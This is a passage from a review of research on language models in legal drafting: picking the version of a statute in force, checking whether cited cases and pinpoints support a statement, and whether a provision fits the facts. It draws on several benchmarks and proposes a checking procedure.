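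Applying the Code to a case under the old law accounts for 69% to 94% of the weighted errors, depending on the model, while the reverse mistake accounts for at most 14%. Huang and colleagues weighted the errors so that each missed provision counts as 1/K in a case that requires K provisions.

The models do seem to have learned the rules. Huang and colleagues gave them 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or an earlier statute, and the models got 88% to 100% right. On 16 questions about the transitional rules, all nine models scored above 80%. These tests are much easier than a real case, since each question has two options and guessing would get half right. The questions on the transitional rules also name their subject and include the decisive fact, for example that a contract predates the Code, whereas in a real case the model has to work out without prompting that the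 date matters.

### Hints and longer reasoning

The reminder contains no legal rule, yet it raised the old-law score of all nine models in the table. A longer hint that also explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions raised some models' scores further. Qwen3-80B's score, for example, rose from 0.028 to 0.386 with the reminder and to 0.512 with the longer hint. But even the better results reach only about half of the full score.

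Longer reasoning improved scores less reliably. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.021 with no reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 at every setting. The version of Qwen3-30B without reasoning scored 0.292, the best unprompted result of the main experiment, and hints lowered its score. The reasoning version scored 0.020.

Scores on three general reasoning tests hardly predicted the old-law scores when models got no hint (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.19, where 1 would mean identical rankings). With the longer hint, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76, though they are based on only 10 to 13 model settings. Apparently a capable model can work out the right version of the law but often doesn't do so unless prompted.

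Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' word choices. Wherever a model's reasoning mentioned a statute's name or its period of validity, they computed the entropy of its prediction:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v (a word or part of one). Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. In all four models that the researchers could run themselves, hints raised both the score and the entropy. With the longer hint, Qwen3-30B's entropy rose from 0.315 to 0.462 and its score from 0.020 to 0.450. This fits the idea that models settle on the Code too early and that a hint makes them reconsider, but higher entropy does not prove that a model compared two statutes.

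Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on cases under the old law. A hint that simply made models favour old statutes would also raise scores on those cases, but it would cause errors in cases governed by the Code.

The study's results for newer models, which were tested without hints, suggest that such a trade-off is possible. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium effort, its score on old-law cases rose from 0.124 to 0.410, the best result of any newer model, but its score on cases under the Code fell from 0.788 to 0.682. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 0.323 on old-law cases. The newer models do better, but all of them still favour the Code. The study does not cover OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Fable models.

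### Using the courts' citations as labels

TALD-Bench treats the provisions cited in each judgment as the correct answer. This made it practical to test more than 50,000 cases, and the labels come from judges who decided real disputes. Because the Code has a different name from the laws it replaced, a citation usually shows which version the court chose.

The labels are not fully reliable, though. Two legally trained team members checked that the program had extracted the text correctly in about 1% of the judgments, but they did not check whether the court had chosen the right law. A court may also cite only the provisions it needs for its ruling, so a model loses points for adding another that is equally relevant. Some exceptions depend on questions of judgment, such as whether the Code protects the parties better, so two competent judges could produce different labels for the same facts.

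The wording of the task may also have lowered the scores. The version without a hint begins "If you encounter the following legal case", which a model could take as a question about today's law. Even so, a lawyer who saw a 2016 contract in the facts should notice that an earlier version of the law might apply. The wording is also unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.82 against 0.01.

### Outdated knowledge and date-filtered search

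A model can also choose the wrong version because the law was amended after the model's training ended and it has no access to other sources. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this problem separately from the preference for recent law, using 312 questions on six German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions with answers, and two senior law students and a lawyer rejected more than half, often because the amendment was only editorial or did not change the result.

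In 115 of the questions, the law changed after the tested models' training. One is about a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection needed a handwritten signature before January 1, 2025, but an email is now enough. The other 197 questions require an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 although a judge is available. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment of August 2017 allows it. In another, an auditor's negligence in 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped liability at €1 million, but the present cap of €1.5 million would allow liability for the whole loss.

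Prior and colleagues compared four ways for a model to answer legal questions. The model used its memory alone, searched the web, or received provisions from one of two date-filtered systems. Both systems take the date of the events from the question and remove every version of the law that was not in force on that date. In both, the model names the relevant statute. One system then finds provisions whose text resembles the question, while the other lets the model choose provisions from the table of contents.

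The table shows the percentage of answers that an LLM judge marked as having a fully correct outcome. The judge's marks agreed well with an expert's. The lower three rows cover the 113 questions that depend on a single older provision.

| Questions | Model | Memory alone | Web search | Date filter, similar text | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
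| Law changed after training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| Older version governs | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Older version governs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Older version governs | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |

The date filter helped every model on both kinds of question. Removing it for a subset of the questions substantially reduced accuracy, whereas the search method used within the right period made little difference.

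ChatGPT-5.1's 40% score from memory overstates its knowledge of the law. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, which guessing would get right about half the time, and the model's legal reasoning was fully correct in none of its 115 answers. But even when models received no legal texts, the instructions were to rely only on the texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions in its row, so its score from memory is partly a result of following that instruction.

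Models using web search did worse on older law. Prior and colleagues split the questions that need an older version of the law into those before and after October 30, 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later ones. Search engines tend to return current pages, which could explain this. Without web search, the difference was small and could have been chance, so they describe their evidence that models favor recent law as mixed.

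That does not contradict TALD-Bench, because Prior and colleagues compared older superseded law with newer superseded law, whereas Huang and colleagues compared superseded law with current law. A model could favour current law every time and still show no difference in the German comparison.

A date filter can retrieve the wrong law if it is given the wrong date. Each German question was written around one decisive date, which a simple search pattern can find. The shopkeeper's case mentions three years, 2016, 2020 and 2023, and a filter that used the year of the court case would retrieve the Civil Code and exclude the governing law. Even with the right date, the filter would fail in the inheritance case, because a transitional rule overrides the choice of law by date.

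### What the wrong version costs

The Thai benchmark *NitiBench+* includes an audit of 156,650 court decisions. In 50.7% of them, the court cited at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share is 67.1%.

To measure the effect on answers, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the sections the court had relied on. Each model answered once with the text in force on the day of the decision and once with the current text. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The text the court applied in 2014 did not cover siblings. A model given the 2015 text wrongly awarded the sister the money.

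Three LLM judges marked the answers from 0 to 10 by the standard of the Thai bar examination. Reading the current text lowered the average mark as follows:

| Change since the decision | Loss in marks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 0.00 |
| Amended, the relevant rule changed | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 0.79 |

These losses are modest, partly because many answers were poor with either text. The models that answered best lost the most, up to 1.35 marks on repealed law. Where an amendment had changed the rule, the score for citing the right section numbers fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so checking section numbers would miss nearly all the decline in answer quality.

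When the models had to search for the sections themselves, an index filtered by date recovered 0.11 marks on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. In 48% of cases, it returned the sections the court had used, compared with 40% for an index of current law.

The benchmark has a weakness because it filters by the date of the decision rather than the date of the events. The two dates usually lead to the same text when the events are recent, but in the shopkeeper's case a filter set to 2023 would select the Civil Code. The researchers also say that none of the 53 legal benchmarks they reviewed grades models on the version of the law, but their list includes TALD-Bench, which does.

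*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recall the history of Chinese statutes. In one task, the model is given a law's name and a date and has to name the version in force. The best of eight models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, got 60.6% right. The same model got 92.9% right when it only had to say whether a named version was in force on a given date, but guessing would have scored about 50% on that task.

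On average, in 85% of the mistakes in the first task, the model named the right law but gave the wrong version label, such as the wrong year of amendment, or no label. Some of these mistakes may be only differences in naming, since confusing an "amendment" with a "revision" also counts as an error. Reasoning changed the kind of error more than the number of errors. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out fewer labels but invented more.

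The better models made few mistakes with dates within a case. GPT-5.4 correctly calculated the number of days between two events 98% of the time and did equally well at putting events in order. So a checker can reasonably use a model to build the timeline of a case, but should get the history of the statutes from a database.

### Rebuilding a statute from its amendments

That database may not exist. Legislatures often publish an amendment as a set of instructions, such as "in section 5, replace 'six months' with 'one year'". Somebody has to apply the instructions to produce the current text, which is called consolidation. Germany has no official machine-readable database of its past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues had to take theirs from a private website.

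Language models are not yet a dependable substitute. In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) tested models on 908 pairs of amendments and laws from four major German codes. The models rebuilt the statute exactly in 50.3% of cases after a single amendment and 20.51% after several. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) cite these results in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, a study of how LLM judges handle outdated documents.

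In the same experiment, the rebuilt texts were 93% to 99% similar to the official ones, but high similarity does not guarantee legal accuracy. A statute that says €1.5 million where it should say €1 million is almost identical to the correct text. A misplaced comma can also prevent an exact match without changing the law, so 50.3% does not mean that half of the texts were legally wrong. A person would have to read the differences to find out how many were.

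An older approach turns each instruction into a small program. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023) describes early work on such a system, which would apply changes exactly as written. Such a program can stop and report an error if the words to be replaced are not in the text, whereas a language model may produce a fluent sentence that no legislature adopted.

### A procedure for choosing the version

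These results suggest dividing the work. A language model can find the events, a dated database can supply the law, and written rules can handle the exceptions that do not depend on judgment. For each provision cited in a draft, a checker could do the following:

1. List every dated event in the case, with the sentence it comes from. Include the signing of contracts, deaths, injuries, missed payments and steps in the court proceedings, and mark any date that the parties dispute.
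2. Decide which event matters for the issue that the provision addresses. For the meaning of a silent guarantee it is the signing, and for late rent it is the date the rent was due. One case can need different dates for different provisions.
3. Select the version for which *start date ≤ decisive date < end date*. The database must keep repealed laws, and a missing record is not proof that a law was not in force.
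4. Apply the transitional rules. Some only need facts, such as whether an estate had been settled before 2021. Others need a legal judgment, such as whether the new law protects the parties better.
5. Compare the selected version with the one in the draft. If the law has kept its name through several amendments, compare the quoted wording, since a citation need not include a date.
6. Send the case to a human if the decisive event or its date is in dispute and the possible answers lead to different versions. Do the same if an exception needs a legal judgment or the database has a gap.

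In the shopkeeper's case, the program would list the signing in 2016, the due date in 2020 and the court case in 2023. It would choose the signing, retrieve Article 19 of the Security Law and flag a draft that relied on Article 686 of the Code. A lawyer would still have to confirm that no exception applies.

Suppose the guarantee is undated. If the lender says that the shopkeeper signed in 2016 and the shopkeeper says 2018, the program can continue, because the Security Law was in force in both years. If the lender says December 2020 and the shopkeeper says February 2021, the date determines whether the lender can demand the money now or must pursue the friend first. The program should then show both versions and let the judge decide from the evidence when the shopkeeper signed.

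## Checking that the cited source supports the statement

Once a checker has found the right version of a source, it can compare the source's text with what the draft attributes to it. This takes three separate tests. The quoted words have to appear in the source, the pinpoint has to lead to the passage that matters, and the source has to support the proposition, which is the statement the draft cites it for. Each test can fail on its own:

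- In a lawsuit against the game publisher Take-Two, the plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts to punish bad-faith conduct. The case does deal with that power, but the quoted sentence does not appear in it.
- A court opinion cited page 364 of a decision about one of Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that courts must read a company's statements in context. When Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, changed the page to 371 as a test, the citation pointed to a description of competition among casinos in Atlantic City.
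- In a defamation case, the defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that the plaintiff must prove exactly what was said and who said it. The decision is real but does not deal with that question.

Liu and colleagues took the first and last examples from real court filings.

A program can check a quotation by string matching, which means searching the source for the same sequence of characters. It first has to remove differences that don't matter. Lawyers write "[T]he" when they capitalise a letter that is lower-case in the source, and they mark omissions with dots. The program should ignore the brackets and the change of case, and search for the words on either side of the dots separately, in the right order. It should also ignore differences in hyphens and line breaks, which cause false alarms. It should not simply accept near matches, because a quotation that leaves out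 the word "not" differs from the source by only three letters but has the opposite meaning.

String matching cannot test a paraphrase, so checkers use textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". Article 577 of China's Civil Code, on breach of contract, supports the statement that a party in breach may owe compensation and contradicts the statement that breach has no legal consequences. The claim that a tenant in arrears owes double the rent is "not found", because the article does not cover this.

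When a citation gives a pinpoint page, the checker applies the same methods to that page alone, and should then check the rest of the decision. If another page supports the statement, the lawyer can quickly correct the page number. If no page supports it, the argument may lack legal authority.

### An agent that searches for the source

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from US federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are language models' summaries of what a case decided, taken from *Large Legal Fictions*. Liu and colleagues checked these by hand and found only 42 correct.

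The table lists the five types of error and the percentage of each that three checkers caught in the 390 test excerpts.

| Error | How it arose | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Invented volume, reporter and page | 100 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Wrong case name | Name or reference swapped with that of another real case | 100 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Wrong pinpoint | An earlier page of the same decision | 52.8 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
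| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2 | 78.6 | 71.7 |
| Misrepresented content | The court's ruling altered, or misstated by a model | 83.2 | 60.3 | 66.4 |

GPT-5 and Gemini worked as agents, meaning that each model chose one action at a time and received the result before choosing the next. They had eight possible actions: look up a citation in CourtListener, search CourtListener by keyword, search the web, download a decision, search within it, read selected lines, take notes, or stop to reason. After each action, the agent updated a written record of every citation, quotation and ruling in the excerpt, marking each as correct, fabricated or pending. Liu and colleagues had also tried another design, in which the agent lost track of its verdicts in long runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had similar tools but used its own workflow.

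One brief cited pages 608–09 of the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk* for two phrases, "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs". GPT-5 downloaded the decision and confirmed both quotations. The copy had no page numbers, so GPT-5 left the page citation marked as pending and searched the web. One document placed the second phrase on page 608 but the first on page 605, outside the cited range. The first phrase may occur twice in the decision. A careful human checker would have looked for a second occurrence, but GPT-5 did not.

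Across all error types, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%. Without search tools, its recall was 58.2%. Claude Code caught fewer errors, with a recall of 62.8%, but its precision was 76.1%. Based on the published percentages, the test excerpts contained about 314 errors, so GPT-5 raised about 385 false alarms and Claude Code about 60. GPT-5's total is about one false alarm per excerpt, and most excerpts contain only a few citations. A court clerk using GPT-5 would spend more time on false alarms than on errors. Real filings usually contain fewer errors than this test set, which would lower the precision of both systems.

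Some of the false alarms are genuine citations that are missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged far more of these than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations from other sources, such as decisions that cite the same case, and left 33 undecided. Claude Code flagged the fewest, but it often searched for the decision's content. That can locate the right case without checking the reference number.

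Every checker did worst on pinpoint errors. Claude Code's 3.6% looks like a misprint, and its printed margin of error of 14 points is implausible, but 3.6% is consistent with its overall recall. Excluding pinpoints, GPT-5 caught about 91% of the errors and Claude Code about 75%. Liu and colleagues mainly blame missing data for the poor pinpoint results. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, since official page numbers often come from commercial publishers.

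GPT-5 also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 40% of the excerpts, and it reached the 30-step limit in 30% of them. Of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined, 37% were still unchecked when the agent ran out of steps. Another 31% came from simpler failures, such as ending early or returning an answer in the wrong format. Whole briefs would make this worse. The longest one they collected has over 1,000 citations.

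### The right case but the wrong page

Models miss wrong pinpoints even when they are given the cited page, so missing page numbers cannot be the whole explanation. Verma gave 14 model configurations a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation had no pinpoint. The task was to decide whether the source supported the statement and explain why.

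The sound examples were real citations from court opinions and from briefs to the US Supreme Court. Verma made the faulty ones by changing the citation but not the sentence it supported. The models caught 93% to 100% of the faulty citations when the replacement was an unrelated case, and 74% to 93% when it was another case cited in the same opinion. When Verma changed only the page, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

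The models tended to accept any page on the right topic. Pages of one decision concern the same dispute and often the same legal doctrine, so they share most of their vocabulary. In the casino example, GPT-5 accepted page 371 and explained that the case "explicitly says" courts must consider a statement in its context, but nothing of the kind appears on that page. About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses included a similar invented confirmation. A lawyer who reads only the explanation would be more confident in a wrong citation than before the check.

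Verma then tried a stricter prompt, telling the model to look for any quoted words, to judge the page rather than the case, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the page contains the words or a close paraphrase. The table shows some of the results for court opinions, in percentages.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged, stricter prompt |
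|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 66.2 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |

With the stricter prompt, every model caught more errors but also flagged more sound citations. Suppose an opinion has 100 citations with pinpoints, and 5 of the pinpoints are wrong. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 would catch 3 of the errors on average and raise about 12 false alarms. The stricter prompt would catch two-thirds of an additional error on average and add 6 false alarms. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same change would catch three-quarters of an additional error and add only 1 false alarm, although the model would still miss about half of the wrong pinpoints. The number of false alarms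 added for each extra error caught therefore varies a great deal between models, and a court should measure it before choosing a model.

String matching would catch many of these errors at a lower cost than a language model. Most of the wrong-page examples contain a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words do not appear on the cited page. In the other 8%, the words do appear on the substituted page, so the citation may not have been wrong. It makes sense to run string matching first and use a language model only for cases that string matching cannot resolve. The stricter prompt is still useful, because it also raised GPT-5's recall by 10.5 points on examples without quotations, which string matching cannot check.

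The labels are also imperfect. A court may discuss a point over several pages, so a changed page can still support the statement. Three legal analysts who labelled small samples agreed with the expected label in 84% to 88% of cases. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore be correct answers, though this is unlikely to explain a recall as low as 37%.

### Why another benchmark reports 97% accuracy

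*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports much better results. Its benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. Each claim imitates an explanatory parenthetical, the short note that a US lawyer puts in brackets after a citation to explain what the case decided. The decisions support a quarter of the claims and contradict half, and the remaining quarter are not found in them. Seven models each received one claim at a time, along with the full decision. Gemini 3 Flash classified 97% of the claims correctly, and five of the others classified at least 90% correctly.

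A language model wrote supported claims from each decision and then altered them according to instructions. For contradicted claims, it reversed the outcome, changed a condition, swapped one name for another or attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. For "not found" claims, it added a precedent the decision never mentions, a plausible detail such as a filing date, or an argument nobody had raised. Gemini 3 Flash, which got the top score, extracted the real parentheticals that served as models for the claims and apparently wrote the claims too, which may have helped its score.

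Several differences in design explain the gap between PARCEL's results and Verma's. PARCEL has no pinpoints, so a claim counts as supported if any part of the decision supports it, and the error that Verma's models made cannot occur. PARCEL's false claims also differ from the decision in substance, whereas Verma's wrong-page examples are often true of the case as a whole. Half of PARCEL's claims contradict the decision, and the models did well on these, which raises the overall accuracy. Finally, PARCEL's claims summarise the decision itself, but lawyers writing real briefs often cite a case by analogy, for a rule that the court applied to quite different facts. PARCEL is closest to Verma's test with unrelated cases, where the models also did very well.

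In PARCEL, the seven models together accepted 15.4% of the "not found" claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. A model can spot a contradiction by finding one conflicting sentence, but it has to check the whole decision to establish that something is missing. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the "not found" claims, although its overall accuracy was 81%.

Claims that mention a precedent the decision never cites were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 72%. String matching would help here too, because a search for the precedent's name would find nothing. Claims that credit a ruling to the wrong judges were the hardest of the contradictions, at 86%. A text search cannot help with these, because the words appear in the decision but are attributed to someone else.

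Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, for example by majority vote, because all seven failed on only 8 claims. But at least four failed on 158 claims, so a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time, less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

LePhantomCite falls between the other two in difficulty. Its agents had to find the decision before reading it, and GPT-5 caught 83% of the misrepresented content. None of the three studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Fable models, so current checkers may do better.

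### Research tools that retrieve their sources

Companies that sell legal research software use retrieval-augmented generation to try to prevent unsupported statements. The program searches a legal database and gives the language model the documents it finds, so that the model can base its answer on them instead of on its training data. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool.

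Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim with 202 questions in spring 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated fact or law, or cited a source that did not support a key statement. By this measure, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. Lawyers often quote these rates as 17% and 33%. They are shares of all questions, not of citations, and most of the cited cases were real.

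Refusing to answer also improves a tool's figures. Ask Practical Law AI gave no answer, or one without sources, to about 62% of the questions. Close to half of its remaining answers contained an error. Lexis+ AI was fully accurate on 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 42%. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain a mistake.

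Many of the errors would pass checks that the cited source exists and contains the quoted words. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court reported the company's announcement that it would recognise users' "full intellectual property protection" for what they made in its online game. Westlaw's tool attributed this position to the court. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision that had struck it down. Such mistakes come from misreading whose position a passage states or missing what the court went on to decide. A checker that compares the statement with only one extracted paragraph is likely to repeat them.

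These tools have changed since 2024. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the products on sale in December 2026 perform. They are still useful, mainly as a record of how retrieval can go wrong.

In a more recent test based on legislation, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared eight experimental systems on 317 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four language models. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and counted those that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

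| System | Law | Faulty claims | Answers with at least one faulty claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search with GPT-5 | GDPR | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Keyword search with GPT-5 | Civil code | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Search by meaning with Llama 3.1 8B | GDPR | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| Keyword search with Llama 3.1 8B | Civil code | 17.9% | 45.8% |

The two percentages differ so much because an answer contains many claims. GPT-5's answers about the GDPR contained 18 claims on average, so even with a small error rate per claim, one answer in five had at least one error. For a court, the error rate per document matters more, since a single false statement of law can undermine a judgment.

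Das and colleagues also report a "strict" rate that counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the ordinary rate, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3% in the table. The two rates are evidently based on different comparisons, so readers cannot use them to tell how many faulty claims were contradicted and how many only lacked support.

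A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions. The ranking of the systems changed considerably, though Das and colleagues see the results as confirmation. GPT-5 with keyword search, the best system on the civil code in the first test, made an error in 33.8% of its answers, compared with 9.9% for GPT-4 with the same search. Systems often did worst on questions with a false premise, such as one asking how companies must file their assessments in a public registry, which the GDPR does not require. Error rates on the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR ranged from 11.5% to 53.9%. Drafting for a court carries the same risk, because a party's claim may assume a legal duty that does not exist.

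Developers can build a support check into a tool that writes legal text. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes the answer and a second checks each claim against its cited passage, without access to the first model's reasoning. On 148 claims labelled by two people with legal training, the second model flagged poorly supported claims with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88. It also sorted claims into supported, partly supported, unsupported and wrongly cited, but these categories agreed only weakly with the human labels, so the flags are more useful than the categories.

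Using the review to trigger automatic rewriting made the answers worse. The normal version of the system accepts nearly every first draft because it requires only the correct format. It produced answers that were right and cited passages the search had returned 70.8% of the time. When Qian and colleagues required nearly every claim to pass the review, the system rewrote almost every answer, and that share fell to 48.1%. For court documents, it seems safer to send flagged claims to a person.

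### What carries over to statutes

All three benchmarks for checkers (LePhantomCite, PARCEL and Verma's) use case law, and Verma deliberately left out statutes and regulations. Das and colleagues did use legislation, but they measured how often systems misreport it, which does not show how well a checker would detect the errors.

The quotation test should be easier with statutes, because provisions are short and their official text is usually free to read. Hu, Xiao and colleagues already use simple rules to compare quoted Chinese provisions with the official wording. Pinpoints should also be easier to check, because paragraph numbers are part of the law and do not depend on a publisher's page layout. However, neighbouring paragraphs share as much vocabulary as neighbouring pages, so a model given the wrong paragraph may well accept it.

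Testing support is harder, because a provision often depends on text elsewhere. In one PARCEL example, a decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim described the offense as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. Nearly all the models answered "supported", but the official answer is "not found" because the decision gives only the section number. The description is still correct, and a lawyer would not object to it. The models apparently relied on what they had learned about the section in training, whereas a checker that retrieved the section could have confirmed the claim from its text.

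With legislation, this need for a second text is common. Suppose a draft states that, under Article 8 of the GDPR, a company may never process a 14-year-old's data without a parent's approval. The article does set the age for a child's own consent at 16, so a model that reads only that sentence would probably accept the statement. It is wrong for three reasons:

- An exception later in the same paragraph lets EU countries lower the age to as little as 13.
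- A cross-reference limits the article to processing based on consent under Article 6. A shop that needs the child's address to deliver an order may be able to rely on another legal ground.
- The article covers only "information society services" offered directly to a child. Article 4 defines that term by referring to a separate EU directive, which broadly limits it to online services that someone normally pays for.

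Before checking whether an article supports a statement, a checker should therefore collect the whole article, the definitions of its terms and every provision it refers to. For Chinese law, it should also collect any judicial interpretation of the article. The model can then compare the draft with all of these texts, and should name the ones its verdict depends on so that a lawyer can read them. If any of these texts is missing from the database, the checker should report the claim as undecided. In the GDPR example, without the national law that sets the age at which a child can consent to data processing, the checker could not tell whether a 14-year-old needs a parent's approval.

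## Checking that the provision applies to the facts

A draft can quote a real, current provision accurately and still rely on the wrong one. A provision governs a case only if the facts meet its conditions. Lawyers call this form of argument the legal syllogism:

1. Major premise: if conditions A, B and C hold, consequence R follows.
2. Minor premise: in this case, A, B and C hold.
3. Conclusion: R follows in this case.

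Whether a provision applies depends on both the major premise (the legal rule) and the minor premise (the facts of the case). Checks on existence, version and support concern only the major premise, so a checker also needs the facts.

Article 269 of China's Criminal Law, for example, turns a theft into a robbery if the thief uses violence to get away. Suppose a man steals a camera worth 5,000 yuan from a shop. Three days later, the shopkeeper recognises him across town and grabs his arm. The man punches the shopkeeper, causing a minor injury, and runs. A draft judgment quotes Article 269 word for word and convicts him of robbery.

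| Condition in Article 269 | Facts | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The person commits theft, fraud or snatching | He stole the camera | Yes |
| The person uses or threatens violence on the spot | He punched the shopkeeper three days later, elsewhere | No |
| The purpose is to conceal the loot, resist arrest or destroy evidence | He wanted to escape | Yes |

One condition is not met, so the man is guilty of theft and intentional injury instead. On these facts, each carries up to three years in prison, whereas robbery carries at least three. If the shopkeeper had chased him out of the shop and he had thrown the punch during the chase, Article 269 would have applied, because guidance from the Supreme People's Court treats an immediate pursuit as part of the scene.

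### Comparing citations with the real judgment

The simplest automatic test compares the provisions cited in the draft with those the court cited, assuming that the court chose the right ones. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this test on 501 Chinese criminal cases. A model writes a full judgment from the facts, and a program extracts the articles of the Criminal Law cited in that judgment. Precision is the share of the model's articles that the court also cited, and recall is the share of the court's articles that the model also cited.

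A case from Hu, Xiao and colleagues shows the calculation. A man sold petrol without a licence, taking 83,523 yuan, and later surrendered and pleaded guilty. The court sentenced him to eight months in prison, suspended it for a year of probation, and fined him 20,000 yuan. It cited Articles 225 (illegal business operations), 67 (voluntary surrender), and 72, 73 and 76 (probation). Three models cited the following articles:

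| Model | Articles cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after legal training | 225, 67, 52, 72, 73 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 225, 67 | 2/2 | 2/5 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 225, 67, 64 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.50 |

The trained model loses precision because it cited Article 52, which governs the size of fines and which the court in the petrol case did not list. The court did impose a fine, so the article applies, and Hu, Xiao and colleagues call the citation a correct addition. In a sample judgment that Su and colleagues reproduce, another court fined a fraudster the same amount and cited Article 52. A model that cites the article in both cases therefore gains points in one and loses them in the other. If the court in the petrol case had listed Article 52, the trained model's F1 would be 0.91.

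Reviewing the answer key does not fully solve this. Two law students had to approve every judgment in JuDGE, including its legal references, but a judgment can cite suitable articles and still omit another that applies.

The court's list of articles also depends on its decision. Courts cite Articles 72, 73 and 76 when they grant probation. DeepSeek-R1 proposed 18 months in prison and the untrained Qwen3-8B proposed 12, neither with probation, so each model missed all three articles because of a single decision. All articles also have equal weight, so omitting Article 225, which defines the offence, counts the same as omitting Article 76, which puts the offender under supervision in the community.

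Without training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.50 on the JuDGE test, so most of its citations matched the court's, but it left out half of the articles the court had cited. It did much better at naming the offence, with an F1 of 0.92. Despite the test's flaws, these results suggest that the model usually recognised the crime but omitted accompanying articles, such as those on fines, surrender or probation.

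Adding example judgments to the prompt raised the model's recall to 0.65, and fine-tuning on about 2,000 other judgments raised it to 0.78. So some of the missing citations probably reflected custom, which a model can learn from examples. But the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did worse with examples. The best F1 in the study was 0.774.

### Scores for newer models

*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 3,462 judgments from 2019 to 2024, including civil and administrative cases. The model receives the opening of the judgment, the procedural background and the court's findings of fact, and writes the reasoning and the ruling. A citation counts only if the law's name and the article number both match.

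The table gives the average F1 for provisions in each kind of case. The last column gives the F1 for predicting whether the court upheld, partly upheld or rejected the plaintiff's claims in civil cases.

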